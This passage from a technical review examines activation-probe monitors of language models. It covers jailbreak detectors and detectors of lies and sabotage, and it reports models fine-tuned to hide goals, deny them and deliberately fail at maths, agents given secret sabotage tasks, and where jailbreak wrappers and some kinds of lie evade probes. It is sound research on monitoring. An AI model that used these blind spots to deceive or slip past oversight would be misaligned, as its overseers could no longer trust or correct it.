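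*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) comes closer to testing causes by skipping layers in a Llama-3.1-8B model. It scored how strongly each layer distinguished jailbreaks from benign prompts, then skipped the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal for each prompt. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. But the model's refusal training had been removed, so late layers had little safety behaviour left to override. A model that loses several layers may also just fail to follow an elaborate prompt. And because the method chooses layers by their jailbreak signal, it may skip few layers on benign prompts, which would make the 94% easier to achieve.

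A better test would put many requests in the same wrapper and compare the attacks that succeeded with those that failed. If override causes compliance, the harm signal should fade in successful attacks and persist in failed ones. Neither Hoffend nor Liu and colleagues report this comparison.

### Whether the wording explains the pattern

Hoffend acknowledges a rival explanation, that a fake system message or a long role-play scene may change the activation trajectory because it is unusual text, whatever the request. Hoffend proposed a control that puts a harmless request, such as one for help with baking bread, in the same wrapper, but did not run it.

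Probes can also mistake ordinary phrasing for harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained classifiers to separate harmful from benign prompts using the last token's activations at the last layer. These were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was over 95% accurate on most of those datasets.

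GPT-4o then rewrote each request to remove the harm but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions. After GPT-4o rephrased them, accuracy rose to 83–100% in the six cases tested, so the sentence pattern had caused most of the errors. The classifiers also flagged 40–80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process", which are built around alarming words.

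Transfer was equally poor: classifiers trained on one set of harmful questions caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other sets. This recall was measured at a fixed threshold, so part of the drop may come from shifted scores rather than a lost signal. The harmful and benign training prompts also came from different datasets with different styles, so the study shows what probes learn from badly matched data, and better data might produce better probes.

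Liu and colleagues' data have the same weakness. Their harmful examples are 1,000 captions of explicit images, and their benign examples are 1,000 sentences that another model wrote about the warmth of home life. Vocabulary alone could separate the two sets. This would explain why detection in Qwen3-4B jumps at the first layer, where attention first brings information from the prompt's other words into the last token's state. It would also explain why wrappers hardly affected the middle-layer probes, since the wrappers leave the original words in place.

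Probes at deeper layers seem to depend less on topic. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe at layer 8 largely detected topic, separating two harmless collections of text with an AUROC of 0.866 but harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.933. These results are a good reason to probe the middle layers, but they don't show that the signal fades in later ones.

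### HERALD: the shape of the harm curve

The clearest evidence against fading comes from Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. Their detector, HERALD, reads the last prompt token at every layer and works as follows:

1. At each layer, find the direction v(l) that best separates harmful from benign training prompts. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, with a correction for estimating the covariance matrix from limited data.
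2. For a new prompt, compute p(l), the cosine between its hidden state and that direction.
3. Reduce the resulting curve to seven numbers.
4. Pass these to a neural network with fewer than 300 parameters.

The table shows the seven features for an invented four-layer model with scores of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and an onset threshold of 0.25.

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Score at the last layer | 0.4 |
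| Average score | 0.2 |
| Last score minus first | 0.4 |
| Average bend, \|p(l+1) − 2p(l) + p(l−1)\| | 0.1 |
| Share of steps that rise | 1 |
| Onset, the first layer above the threshold | 3 |
| Score at the onset | 0.3 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, scores for harmful prompts stayed near zero up to about layer 8, then rose steadily to 0.4 or more at the end. Scores for benign prompts stayed flat or wavered. Jailbreak scores also rose, going up in 83% of steps, compared with 58% for prompts about social stereotypes.

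Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts, and tested it on eight benchmarks. They report F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures below are for WildJailbreak, the benchmark of adversarial prompts.

| Model | Classifier on the embedding layer | Differences between fixed layers | HERALD |
|---|---|---|---|
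| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4 | 90.8 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.7 | 88.4 | 94.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 94.2 | 91.0 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6 | 87.8 | 92.1 |

Averaged over all eight benchmarks, HERALD beat the better of these two baselines by 2.8 to 4.6 points. On WildJailbreak, the best of four separate safety classifiers scored 96.9. HERALD's reported scores exceed that only on OLMo2, although Mohammad and Bayazıt write that it outperformed all four classifiers on every model. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, HERALD on OLMo2 trailed the best classifier by 8.4 points.

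Neither baseline in the table is a probe at a well-chosen layer. The embedding layer is the weakest layer to probe, since it contains only the words themselves. It still scores 94.2 on OLMo2, which suggests that most of these jailbreaks can be detected from vocabulary alone. Mohammad and Bayazıt also report that the full curve outperforms the last layer's score alone, most clearly on jailbreaks. But the last layer is often not the best one, and Guo and colleagues' hallucination experiments suggest that a plain average of the scores is a harder baseline to beat.

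The test attacks were also less new than "zero-shot" implies, because WildGuardMix includes adversarial prompts, many of them produced by the same tool that produced WildJailbreak.

Mohammad and Bayazıt's explanation for the rising curve is also doubtful. They argue that jailbreaks hide their intent in early tokens and reveal it step by step, but the curve shows changes across layers at the last token, which can attend to the whole prompt from the first layer on. They also found that the harm score first crosses the threshold at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and about layer 19 for stereotypes. The early crossing for jailbreaks is at least as consistent with distinctive wording as with gradually revealed intent.

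Different training data may explain why the harmfulness signal rises across layers in one study and fades in another. Liu and colleagues trained their probes on plain harmful text, so a jailbreak wrapper can move a prompt away from what those probes detect. HERALD fits a new direction at each layer using data that include jailbreaks, so it can pick up whatever distinguishes jailbreaks at that layer, even if the model's output doesn't depend on it. Retraining HERALD without jailbreaks would test this explanation. If the signal then faded, an operator with good examples of jailbreaks would have less need for the middle layers.

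### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics: changing neighbours

Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), needs no examples of jailbreaks. It compares a new prompt with 800 benign and 800 openly harmful reference prompts:

1. At each layer, sort all 1,600 reference prompts by how close their last-token hidden states are to that of the new prompt.
2. Record the average rank of the ten nearest benign prompts.
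3. Collect these averages into a list with one number per layer.
4. Flag the prompt if its list looks unlike those of benign prompts.

If the ten closest reference prompts are all benign, their ranks run from 1 to 10 and average 5.5. If 30 harmful prompts are closer than any benign one, and ten benign ones follow, the benign prompts rank 31 to 40 and average 35.5. Ranks are easier to compare between layers than raw distances because the norms of hidden states grow with depth.

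MTK's last step is an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that repeatedly picks a layer and a cut-off at random and flags lists that take only a few cuts to separate from the rest. Like a concatenation probe, an isolation forest ignores the order of the layers, so MTK does not model movement from one layer to the next, despite its name.

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on ten kinds of attack against Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.923 to 0.953 across the models, and it was the best of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model. The closest competitor's average was 0.028 lower on Vicuna and about 0.1 lower on the other models. The competitors included HSF, which uses the last layer and averaged between 0.63 and 0.81, but each detector ran at the layers its developers had chosen. In an ablation, the upper half of the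 layers did better than the lower half, and all the layers together did best, but no version used one well-chosen layer.

Although the jailbreaks are new to the detector, the requests inside them may also appear in its harmful reference bank, because Zhang and colleagues built all the attacks from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that also supplied part of the bank. This overlap probably doesn't explain the results, since the detector scored between 0.818 and 0.929 on Llama-2, depending on the benign prompts, when the bank's harmful prompts came from a different dataset.

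MTK rarely flagged harmless questions that resemble harmful requests. With its threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, it flagged 2% of such questions in OR-Bench and caught 95% of one type of attack. A quarter of its benign reference prompts came from OR-Bench, which gave it an advantage on this test. The competing detectors raised fewer false alarms when the researchers gave them similar examples, but most also caught fewer attacks.

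OR-Bench does not settle whether the detector flags harmless prompts for their unusual wording, though, because its questions contain alarming words but no jailbreak wrappers. An anomaly detector trained on ordinary prompts may well flag a harmless but elaborate role-play prompt. Performance also dropped at the stricter thresholds an operator would want. Recall was 74% at a 1% false-positive rate and 19% at 0.1%.

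### Entropy curves and harmless lookalikes

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tested an entropy-based signal on harmless lookalikes, and it failed. They applied the logit lens at eight layers and computed the entropy of the next-token prediction at every position in the prompt. Their best feature on two of the three models is the share of token-to-token steps where entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and up for Gemma-7B. This feature follows entropy across tokens at one layer, so it is not a trajectory through the layers.

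Without a trained classifier, the feature had an average AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma at about 69% of each model's depth. The researchers chose that depth because it gave the best average result in the same tests. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which consist mainly of direct requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about disguised ones.

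The researchers then replaced the benign prompts with harmless ones from JailbreakBench that closely resemble harmful requests. The average AUROC fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma, so the detector usually scored the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. In one pairing on Llama the AUROC was 0.09, so reversing the rule would have given 0.91. The feature evidently responds strongly to something other than harm, perhaps the length or format of a prompt. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that it captures the structure of prompts, and describe their method as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector. They leave comparisons with prompt length, wording and hidden-state probes to future work.

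The evidence for fading is also mixed. The AUROC of a related feature, based on rank correlation, fell from 0.796 at the chosen layer to 0.458 at the last layer in Gemma, but only from 0.798 to 0.718 in Llama and from 0.752 to 0.743 in Qwen.

### Sentinel: a few complementary layers

Liu and colleagues drew a practical conclusion from their layer-by-layer results. If different wrappers fool probes at different depths, a detector should combine layers that fail on different attacks. Their detector, Sentinel, chooses them in four steps:

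1. Train a probe at every layer and discard the layers with a low AUROC.
2. For each remaining layer, record how strongly its probe responds to each of a range of wrappers.
3. Starting with the best layer, add further layers only if their pattern of responses differs enough from those already chosen.
4. Join the hidden states of the chosen layers and train a small network on the result.

Sentinel's selection rule picks five to eight layers, such as layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 in Llama-3.1-8B. Sentinel is similar to the concatenation probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* but nonlinear, and neither models the order of the layers. The selection rule is Sentinel's most useful idea because it is designed to find layers that make different mistakes, which LayerMix's rule is not.

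Sentinel's accuracy was between 0.88 and 0.995 on three sets of harmful prompts for image generators, with no false alarms. These prompts are a fairly easy test because they resemble the explicit captions it was trained on. On 5,000 prompt-injection and jailbreak prompts, it scored 0.912, compared with 0.718 for the best of three other detectors that use the model's internals. But Liu and colleagues also report that their probes flagged 91.1% of these prompts as unsafe, so the accuracy figure seems to be recall alone, which doesn't measure false alarms.

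Another benchmark suggests that Sentinel has a serious problem with false alarms. On a set of toxic and neutral texts, the Llama-3.1-8B version had an accuracy of 0.843, a precision of 0.849 and a recall of 0.991. These figures imply that about 84% of the texts were toxic and that Sentinel flagged about 96% of the neutral ones. Flagging every text would have been just as accurate. Sentinel did much better on multi-turn conversations, reaching 97% accuracy without retraining, though the harmful and benign conversations came from different datasets and may have differed in style.

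Liu and colleagues give no test accuracy for their best single layer. They compare layer 20 with the combined layers only in a two-dimensional plot, where the combination separates the classes more cleanly. Such a plot can't show how much accuracy a classifier would gain from combining layers. Replacing the chosen layers with a less suitable group lowered accuracy from 0.932 to 0.903, so the choice of layers affects accuracy somewhat.

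### The missing single-layer comparison

None of the three detectors that combine layers shows a gain over a probe at its best layer.

| Detector | Layers read | Uses layer order | Test against the best single layer | Attacks held out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERALD | All | Yes | Not in the main comparison | Partly; training includes similar jailbreaks |
| MTK | All | No | No; compares halves of the model | Yes |
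| Entropy trend | One, out of eight examined | No | Reads one layer, chosen on the test data | No classifier to train |
| Sentinel | Five to eight | No | No test scores | Yes, though wrappers guided the choice of layers |

The missing baseline would take almost no extra work to add. The detector in *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026), for example, is a logistic regression on one layer, chosen by cross-validation on the training set. HERALD already computes a linear score at every layer, so its evaluation could include results for the best single layer and for the plain average of the scores.

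Reading several layers could still be worthwhile for robustness. Detectors that combined layers were generally harder to evade than single-layer ones when attackers tailored prompts to the detector, though none was immune.

### Jailbreaks that a last-token probe misses

Nearly all of these detectors read only the last token of the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examined what such a probe misses. Doda trained probes on plain harmful and benign prompts, with no jailbreaks, and each probe read a single hidden state. The probes caught about 95% of unseen harmful requests. When Doda put the same requests into jailbreak templates to make 900 prompts, recall fell to 72.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, 86.9% on Mistral-7B and 63.6% on OLMo3-7B.

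Making the probe larger did not reliably improve recall. Widening it from 64 to 1,024 hidden units raised recall by six points on Llama and by less than one on Mistral, but lowered it by eight on OLMo3. The template evidently moves the last token's state in directions that the probe never learned to use.

Doda then applied the same probes at earlier tokens. He could locate the original request inside the template in 279 of the missed prompts across the three models, and the probe flagged every one of those requests at some token. But the probe also fires at some token in every harmless XSTest prompt, so a monitor that took the highest score over all tokens would catch all 279 jailbreaks and also flag every one of those harmless prompts.

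A model of the whole token sequence did much better. Doda compressed each token's hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to benign ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as switching between a few unobserved states, two in this case, and gives each sequence a probability. The score is the average log-probability ratio per token:

s = [log p(sequence | harmful) − log p(sequence | benign)] / T

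where T is the number of tokens in the user's text. Doda set the threshold on the plain training prompts alone.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught: last token | Jailbreaks caught: token sequence | XSTest false alarms: last token | XSTest false alarms: token sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

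The token-sequence classifier caught 90–94% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed, and it raised fewer false alarms. This is strong evidence that the missing information is available elsewhere in the prompt. It's less clear that the order of the tokens matters, because Doda did not test a classifier on the average of the compressed states. The false-alarm figures also don't show whether the classifier detects harmfulness or just the wording of jailbreak templates. XSTest consists of plain questions, so a detector that only recognised the templates would still catch the jailbreaks and raise few false alarms. Testing the classifier on harmless requests in the same templates would show whether it relies on their wording.

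Doda did not test other layers, so the study can't show whether a probe at another layer would have caught the same attacks at the last token. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it sometimes would, since some wrappers that fooled the late layers did not fool the early ones. An operator could check this by training a probe at each layer on plain prompts and counting how many of the missed jailbreaks each one catches at the same false-alarm rate. If one middle layer caught most of them, there would be little reason to store activations across layers or tokens.

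## Deception: single layers, several layers and several tokens

Activations should be most useful for detecting deception, because a lie may leave no trace in the text, whereas a jailbreak prompt usually contains a harmful request that a monitor can look for. But test results for deception are also the hardest to trust, because researchers first have to establish what the model believed.

### Labelling lies

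Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI classify knowing falsehoods by the evidence of what the model believes. A contextual falsehood contradicts something the conversation plainly states. If a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed, anyone reading the transcript can label the lie, whichever model wrote it. Every other knowing falsehood, such as denying a hidden goal, is introspective, and labelling it requires knowledge of the particular model. Lies about well-known facts fall in between, since nearly any competent model will have learned the truth in training.

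Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, because the same label applies to every model. But a probe trained on them might not detect introspective falsehoods, and testing whether it does requires reliably labeled examples of introspective falsehoods.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) created such lies in *Did you lie?* by fine-tuning two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to follow one of seven hidden behaviours and deny it when asked. The behaviours included assuming that the user is a woman and deliberately doing badly at maths questions in English. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers kept only the denials where this reasoning showed that the model believed otherwise.

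The reasoning might be a recitation, because the training data contained similar passages. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested some of the beliefs with tasks that didn't ask about them. For example, to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model has to choose a masculine or feminine verb ending. The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 used the secret they had learned in 60% of such cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. An earlier model from another group, trained to believe that the user was female, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. That model might not have fully held the belief, so a probe that appeared to miss its lies might have been correct.

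The researchers acknowledge that the procedure is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires detecting the lie, so the test set can include only lies that some method already detects.

### The single-layer baseline

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published a widely used baseline in 2025, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Cooney and colleagues reimplemented it as follows:

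1. Combine a system prompt that calls for either honesty or deception with an unfinished factual statement.
2. Train a classifier on the hidden states of the statement's last five tokens at one layer.
3. Score a new response by averaging over all the tokens of the answer, leaving out any written reasoning.
4. Set the threshold so that it flags 1% of ordinary responses.

The original paper reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using individual token scores instead of each response's average score. Long responses contribute more tokens than short ones, so this threshold won't necessarily flag 1% of responses. When they corrected the mistake, recall fell to 73.2%.

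The baseline did much worse on hidden goals. Its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested to 0.52 on the trained secrets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. A second single-layer probe, which reads the hidden state at the model's yes or no answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the same lies, so they still ranked most lies above most honest answers despite a near-chance balanced accuracy of 0.52. Part of the loss came from a threshold that didn't carry over. Training the secret into the model doesn't fully explain the result either. When the researchers put the gender secret in the system prompt instead, the baseline remained near chance, while the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85.

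Cooney and colleagues searched over layers, classifier types and training data, but their best single-layer probe on GLM 5.1 reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on prompted lies. They suggested probes that use several layers as one possible improvement but did not test any.

### No fixed depth works for every lie

The best single layer also depends on the kind of lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20% and 66% of its depth, using conversations in which the assistant made something up. They tested the probes on four other kinds of lie from the Liars' Bench collection. In one, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, it denies knowing the user's gender. In the other two, both on hazardous topics, the model either gives a multiple-choice answer it believes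 is wrong or denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

The second and third columns below give the AUROC of a logistic probe. The fourth gives the calculated AUROC for the average of its two scores, assuming the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and their noise has a correlation of 0.5. The last column is for a probe trained and tested on the same kind of lie. Unlike the other probes, it reads the end of a follow-up question.

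| Kind of lie | 20% of depth | 66% of depth | Average of the two | Trained on the same lie, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hidden knowledge of gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer on a hazardous topic | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Denial of hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Moving to the deeper layer improves detection of false claims about the model itself but makes detection of wrong answers on hazardous topics much worse. The last column suggests that the deeper layer still contains a usable signal for those wrong answers, but the probe has learned a direction that does not fit them.

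An AUROC of 0.13 means that the learned direction is reversed for these lies. Reversing the score would give 0.87, but an operator would need labelled examples of this kind of lie to know to do so, and the reversed probe would then fail on false claims about the model itself. At the default threshold, the logistic probe caught none of the denials of hazardous knowledge when reading the deeper layer and 1% when reading the earlier one.

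Adding layers doesn't solve this problem. If only one layer's direction is reversed, averaging cancels most of the signal. If both are reversed, averaging reduces the noise and makes the detector more reliably wrong, as in the last row. A concatenation probe trained on the same made-up answers has the same weakness, because nothing in its training data shows that the direction will flip.

Subtracting the deep score from the early score would help in one row, wrong answers on hazardous topics, where the AUROC would be about 0.80 under the same assumptions. The same rule would give 0.39 on false claims about the model itself. A change between layers can therefore help detect a lie, but the rule has to be chosen for the kind of lie.

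Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways, but their results could have other explanations. A denial of hazardous knowledge resembles an ordinary polite refusal, so a probe that had learned to detect misbehaviour in general would also give it a low score. Wrong labels may also contribute, since Cooney and colleagues found errors in Liars' Bench's hazardous-topic data. Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths and ran no significance tests. The reversal was milder in Gemma-2-27B, where a probe at about two thirds of the depth, trained on a wider mix of lies, scored 0.48 and 0.35 on the two hazardous sets.

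### FIBS: more data and four probe designs

One remedy for overly narrow training data is to collect more. Hollinsworth and colleagues built FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a knowing falsehood. About three quarters of the transcripts start from an existing conversation containing an honest or dishonest answer, add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and end with "Yes" or "No". The label applies to this final reply. Since "No" is honest after a lie and dishonest after a truthful answer, a probe can't succeed just by detecting an earlier false statement.

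Another 18% come from models that played deception games, were instructed or pressured to lie, or continued a conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Models other than the monitored ones wrote most of the text, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning.

They trained four probes on the same six layers, from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The last column gives the number of trainable weights for Kimi K3.

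| Probe | How it combines layers | Tokens it reads | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Averages the scores of six linear probes | One, at the end | 43,014 |
| MLP ensemble | Averages the scores of six small neural networks | One, at the end | 11.0 million |
| Covariance probe | Joins the six hidden states at each token | Last user and assistant turns, ignoring order | 5.5 million |
| Axial probe | Attends across layers | Last user and assistant turns, in order | 8.1 million |

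The covariance probe shrinks the joined hidden states at each token t to a vector g(t) of 64 numbers. It then measures how those numbers vary together over the n tokens:

C = (1/n) Σ (g(t) − ḡ)(g(t) − ḡ)ᵀ

where ḡ is the average of g(t). A linear classifier reads features of this matrix together with a separately learned average over the tokens. The matrix can reveal, for example, that two features rise and fall together during an answer, which an average alone would miss. Shuffling the tokens' hidden states would leave the result unchanged.

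The axial probe alternates four times between attention over tokens and attention over layers. A learned marker identifies each layer, so the axial probe is the only one of the four designs that could represent a path through the layers.

All four can use the same scoring method. The researchers append a question and score the conversation twice, once with "Yes." as the model's reply and once with "No.":

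contrast = score with the dishonest reply − score with the honest reply

The subtraction removes anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally. Unlike a difference between layers, it compares two versions of the text.

### Detecting sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where a model acts as an agent with tools. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to repay friends after a holiday, and the agent also has hidden instructions to send $5,000 to someone else. The test used 14 scenarios, each with 25 honest runs and 25 runs with a secret task. After every tool call, the researchers appended "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and computed the contrast.

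A step counted as positive if it came at or after the first action that served the secret task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

On the larger models, the four designs scored within 0.05 of one another, except on Kimi K3, where the axial and covariance probes both scored 0.98, the MLP ensemble 0.94 and the linear ensemble 0.89. The gap on Kimi K3 was wider on BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks with secret goals such as leaking passwords. There, the two multi-token probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 and the two ensembles 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the question appended.

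The differences are much larger, in both directions, for recall at a low false-positive rate. The figures below are percentages of positive steps caught on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Linear ensemble | MLP ensemble | Covariance probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7 | 23.2 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 38.6 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 29.9 |
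| Kimi K3 | 16.4 | 30.5 | 64.5 | 61.2 |

The simplest design caught the most sabotage on Nemotron-3 Ultra and the least on Kimi K3. On Qwen3.5-397B, where all four AUROCs were close, the covariance probe caught 73.0% of the positive steps, the axial probe 50.3% and the MLP ensemble 21.8%.

The researchers set these thresholds on the same steps they tested, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. The false-positive rate is also per step. Honest runs of Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 31 steps, so a 1% rate would produce roughly one false alarm every three runs if the alarms were spread evenly.

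Probe size does not explain the multi-token probes' advantage on Kimi K3, since the MLP ensemble has twice as many weights as the covariance probe. Another possible explanation the researchers considered is that Kimi K3 keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, but keeping earlier reasoning in Nemotron-3's conversations did not give the multi-token probes an advantage there.

The MLP ensemble may have been undertrained. It used settings chosen on a Qwen model, and better settings raised its average validation AUROC on Kimi K3 from 0.917 to 0.946. It was also still improving quickly with more data. Increasing the training set from about 39,000 transcripts to 153,000 raised its AUROC on SHADE-Arena by 0.175, compared with 0.002 for the covariance probe. Kimi K3's Attention Residuals design could be another factor, but the study did not test this.

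### Lies that depend on belief

Sabotage leaves evidence in the transcript, so Hollinsworth and colleagues ran three tests in which the text alone is not enough to tell whether the model is lying.

The first uses multiple-choice questions that a model answered identically ten times out of ten. The researchers then told it that the answer key favoured a different option, and kept the replies that argued for that option without mentioning the key. They asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" A "Yes" was a lie. Here the multi-token probes consistently outperformed the two ensembles. With a threshold set to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts, the axial probe caught 53–97% of the lies on the larger models and flagged 0–7% of the honest replies. The ensembles caught at most 42% of the lies when the model's reasoning was removed from the conversation. But on the two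 models with the fewest active parameters, the multi-token probes flagged 20–97% of honest replies.

A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model itself gave to "Yes" and "No", did nearly as well. Its AUROC was also close to 1 for Qwen3.5-9B and larger models.

The second test uses politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All four probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. On Kimi K3, the probes again differed once thresholds were applied. The axial and covariance probes caught every false answer, the MLP ensemble caught 43% and the linear ensemble 17%, and none flagged an honest answer. These labels are less reliable than the others because a judge model decided whether each answer was false, which does not establish that the tested model knew it was false, and because the researchers discarded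 the 81–92% of answers that fell between clearly false and clearly true.

In the third test, models deny a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the seven secrets from Cooney and colleagues and trained an eighth model, which steers enterprise customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behaves normally with free users. They removed the written reasoning and appended a question about truthfulness. Reading more tokens made almost no difference to the median AUROC over the eight models, which was 0.90 for the linear ensemble, 0.89 for the MLP ensemble, 0.90 for the covariance probe and 0.91 for the axial probe. However, the linear ensemble was clearly better than the axial probe on the model that secretly assumes a female user, scoring 0.90 against 0.81.

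The Bird Labs model gives good evidence that the probes detect more than wording. Its system prompts for enterprise customers and free users differed in a single line. With enterprise customers, its denials of a particular goal were lies, and the axial probe caught 94% of them at a 2% false-positive rate. With free users, the same probe flagged only 2% of its denials of the same goal.

All four probes did badly on the model that deliberately fails at maths, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.64. When the previous turn contained an example of the model doing this, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The model may not have represented its goal of failing when it denied having it in an otherwise empty conversation. If so, a probe could not have detected the goal, however many layers it read.

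The researchers also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It read all 64 layers at every token and had a median AUROC of 0.94. It beat the axial probe on three of the eight models, lost on one and was level on four. No other detector in the study covers every layer, but the oracle is also far larger than any of the probes, so its small lead is only weak evidence that covering every layer helps.

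### The disagreement over hidden goals

These results seem to contradict Cooney and colleagues, who found single-layer probes weak on the same secrets. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two probes directly on the seven shared behaviours. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, while the "did you lie?" probe had scored 0.75.

The two probes differ in training data, architecture, the honest answers used for comparison and how the question is asked. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS serve as a control that isolates the effect of architecture. Their median AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on which of the four deeper layers they read. At the best of these layers, the change of architecture accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap, and the other differences account for the rest. At the worst layer, the FIBS probe was no better than the "did you lie?" probe. The choice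 of layer therefore mattered about as much as the switch to a more complex probe. The researchers identified the best layer from the test results.

Even the 0.09 may overstate the value of the axial design. In this comparison, the transcript included the model's written reasoning, where it states the hidden goal before denying it. The axial probe reads every token of that turn, while the single-layer probes read only the last token. The axial probe may have scored higher because it read the stated goal, which a text monitor could also do. Once the researchers removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, the linear ensemble came within 0.01 of the axial probe. Part of that recovery could come from averaging six layers, which a single-layer probe does not do.

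The follow-up question probably helps too. To say whether it has been truthful, the model has to use attention to gather the relevant information from earlier tokens. If much of that information reaches the last token, reading the other tokens as well would add less to a probe that reads only the last one.

### Layers or tokens

The FIBS study can't isolate the effect of reading several layers, because all four probes read the same six. The two stronger designs read more tokens than the other two and combine the layers before producing a score. Where they perform better, either difference or both could be responsible.

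To separate the effect of using several layers from that of using several tokens, one version of the axial probe could read all the tokens at a single layer, and another could read all six layers at the last token, much as CLAP does for hallucination. Hollinsworth and colleagues report neither version, and they did not vary the number of layers or the range of depth.

The covariance probe combines layers as a concatenation probe would and ignores token order, yet it matched the axial probe on Kimi K3 and caught more sabotage than the axial probe did on Qwen3.5-397B. The gains on these two models therefore evidently do not require modeling how activations change from one layer to the next.

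More training data also helped. On the three largest models, every probe had a higher average AUROC on SHADE-Arena with the full dataset than with a quarter of it, though three of the twelve gains were too small to distinguish from zero. The variety of the data mattered less than one might expect from the problem of reversed directions. With about 39,000 transcripts, doubling the number of source families from 14 to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. However, SHADE-Arena tests one kind of deception, and variety may matter more for a monitor that has to cover several.

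### Following the score over tokens

Some monitors described as tracking trajectories follow the token sequence, which is a different idea from following the layers. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, compute a probe score after every token of a model's written reasoning and study how the score develops. A small network at each of several layers turns each token's hidden state into a vector z(i). The monitor then keeps the largest value so far of each number in that vector:

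m(t) = max of z(1), z(2), …, z(t)

Each layer produces a score from m(t), and a final learned step combines the scores into one point on the curve, which runs over time. The combined probe matched or slightly outperformed single-layer probes, which is consistent with the small gains from averaging layers in hallucination detection.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested detection of harmful responses and mathematical errors in seven reasoning models, and left deception to future work. Their cases closest to deception are the 3–12% where the written reasoning and the final answer disagree about harm, for instance when safe-looking reasoning precedes a harmful answer. At a 5% false-positive rate, a single score and a classifier on the whole curve each caught roughly 40% of these cases, with no significant difference between them.

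Combining tokens improved the prediction of harmful responses. Probes on the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.91 for an average over tokens and 0.925 for the running maximum. In the paper's ICML abstract, which covered only four models, Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported that averaging fell to near-random performance, but the newer and larger set of results contradicts that.

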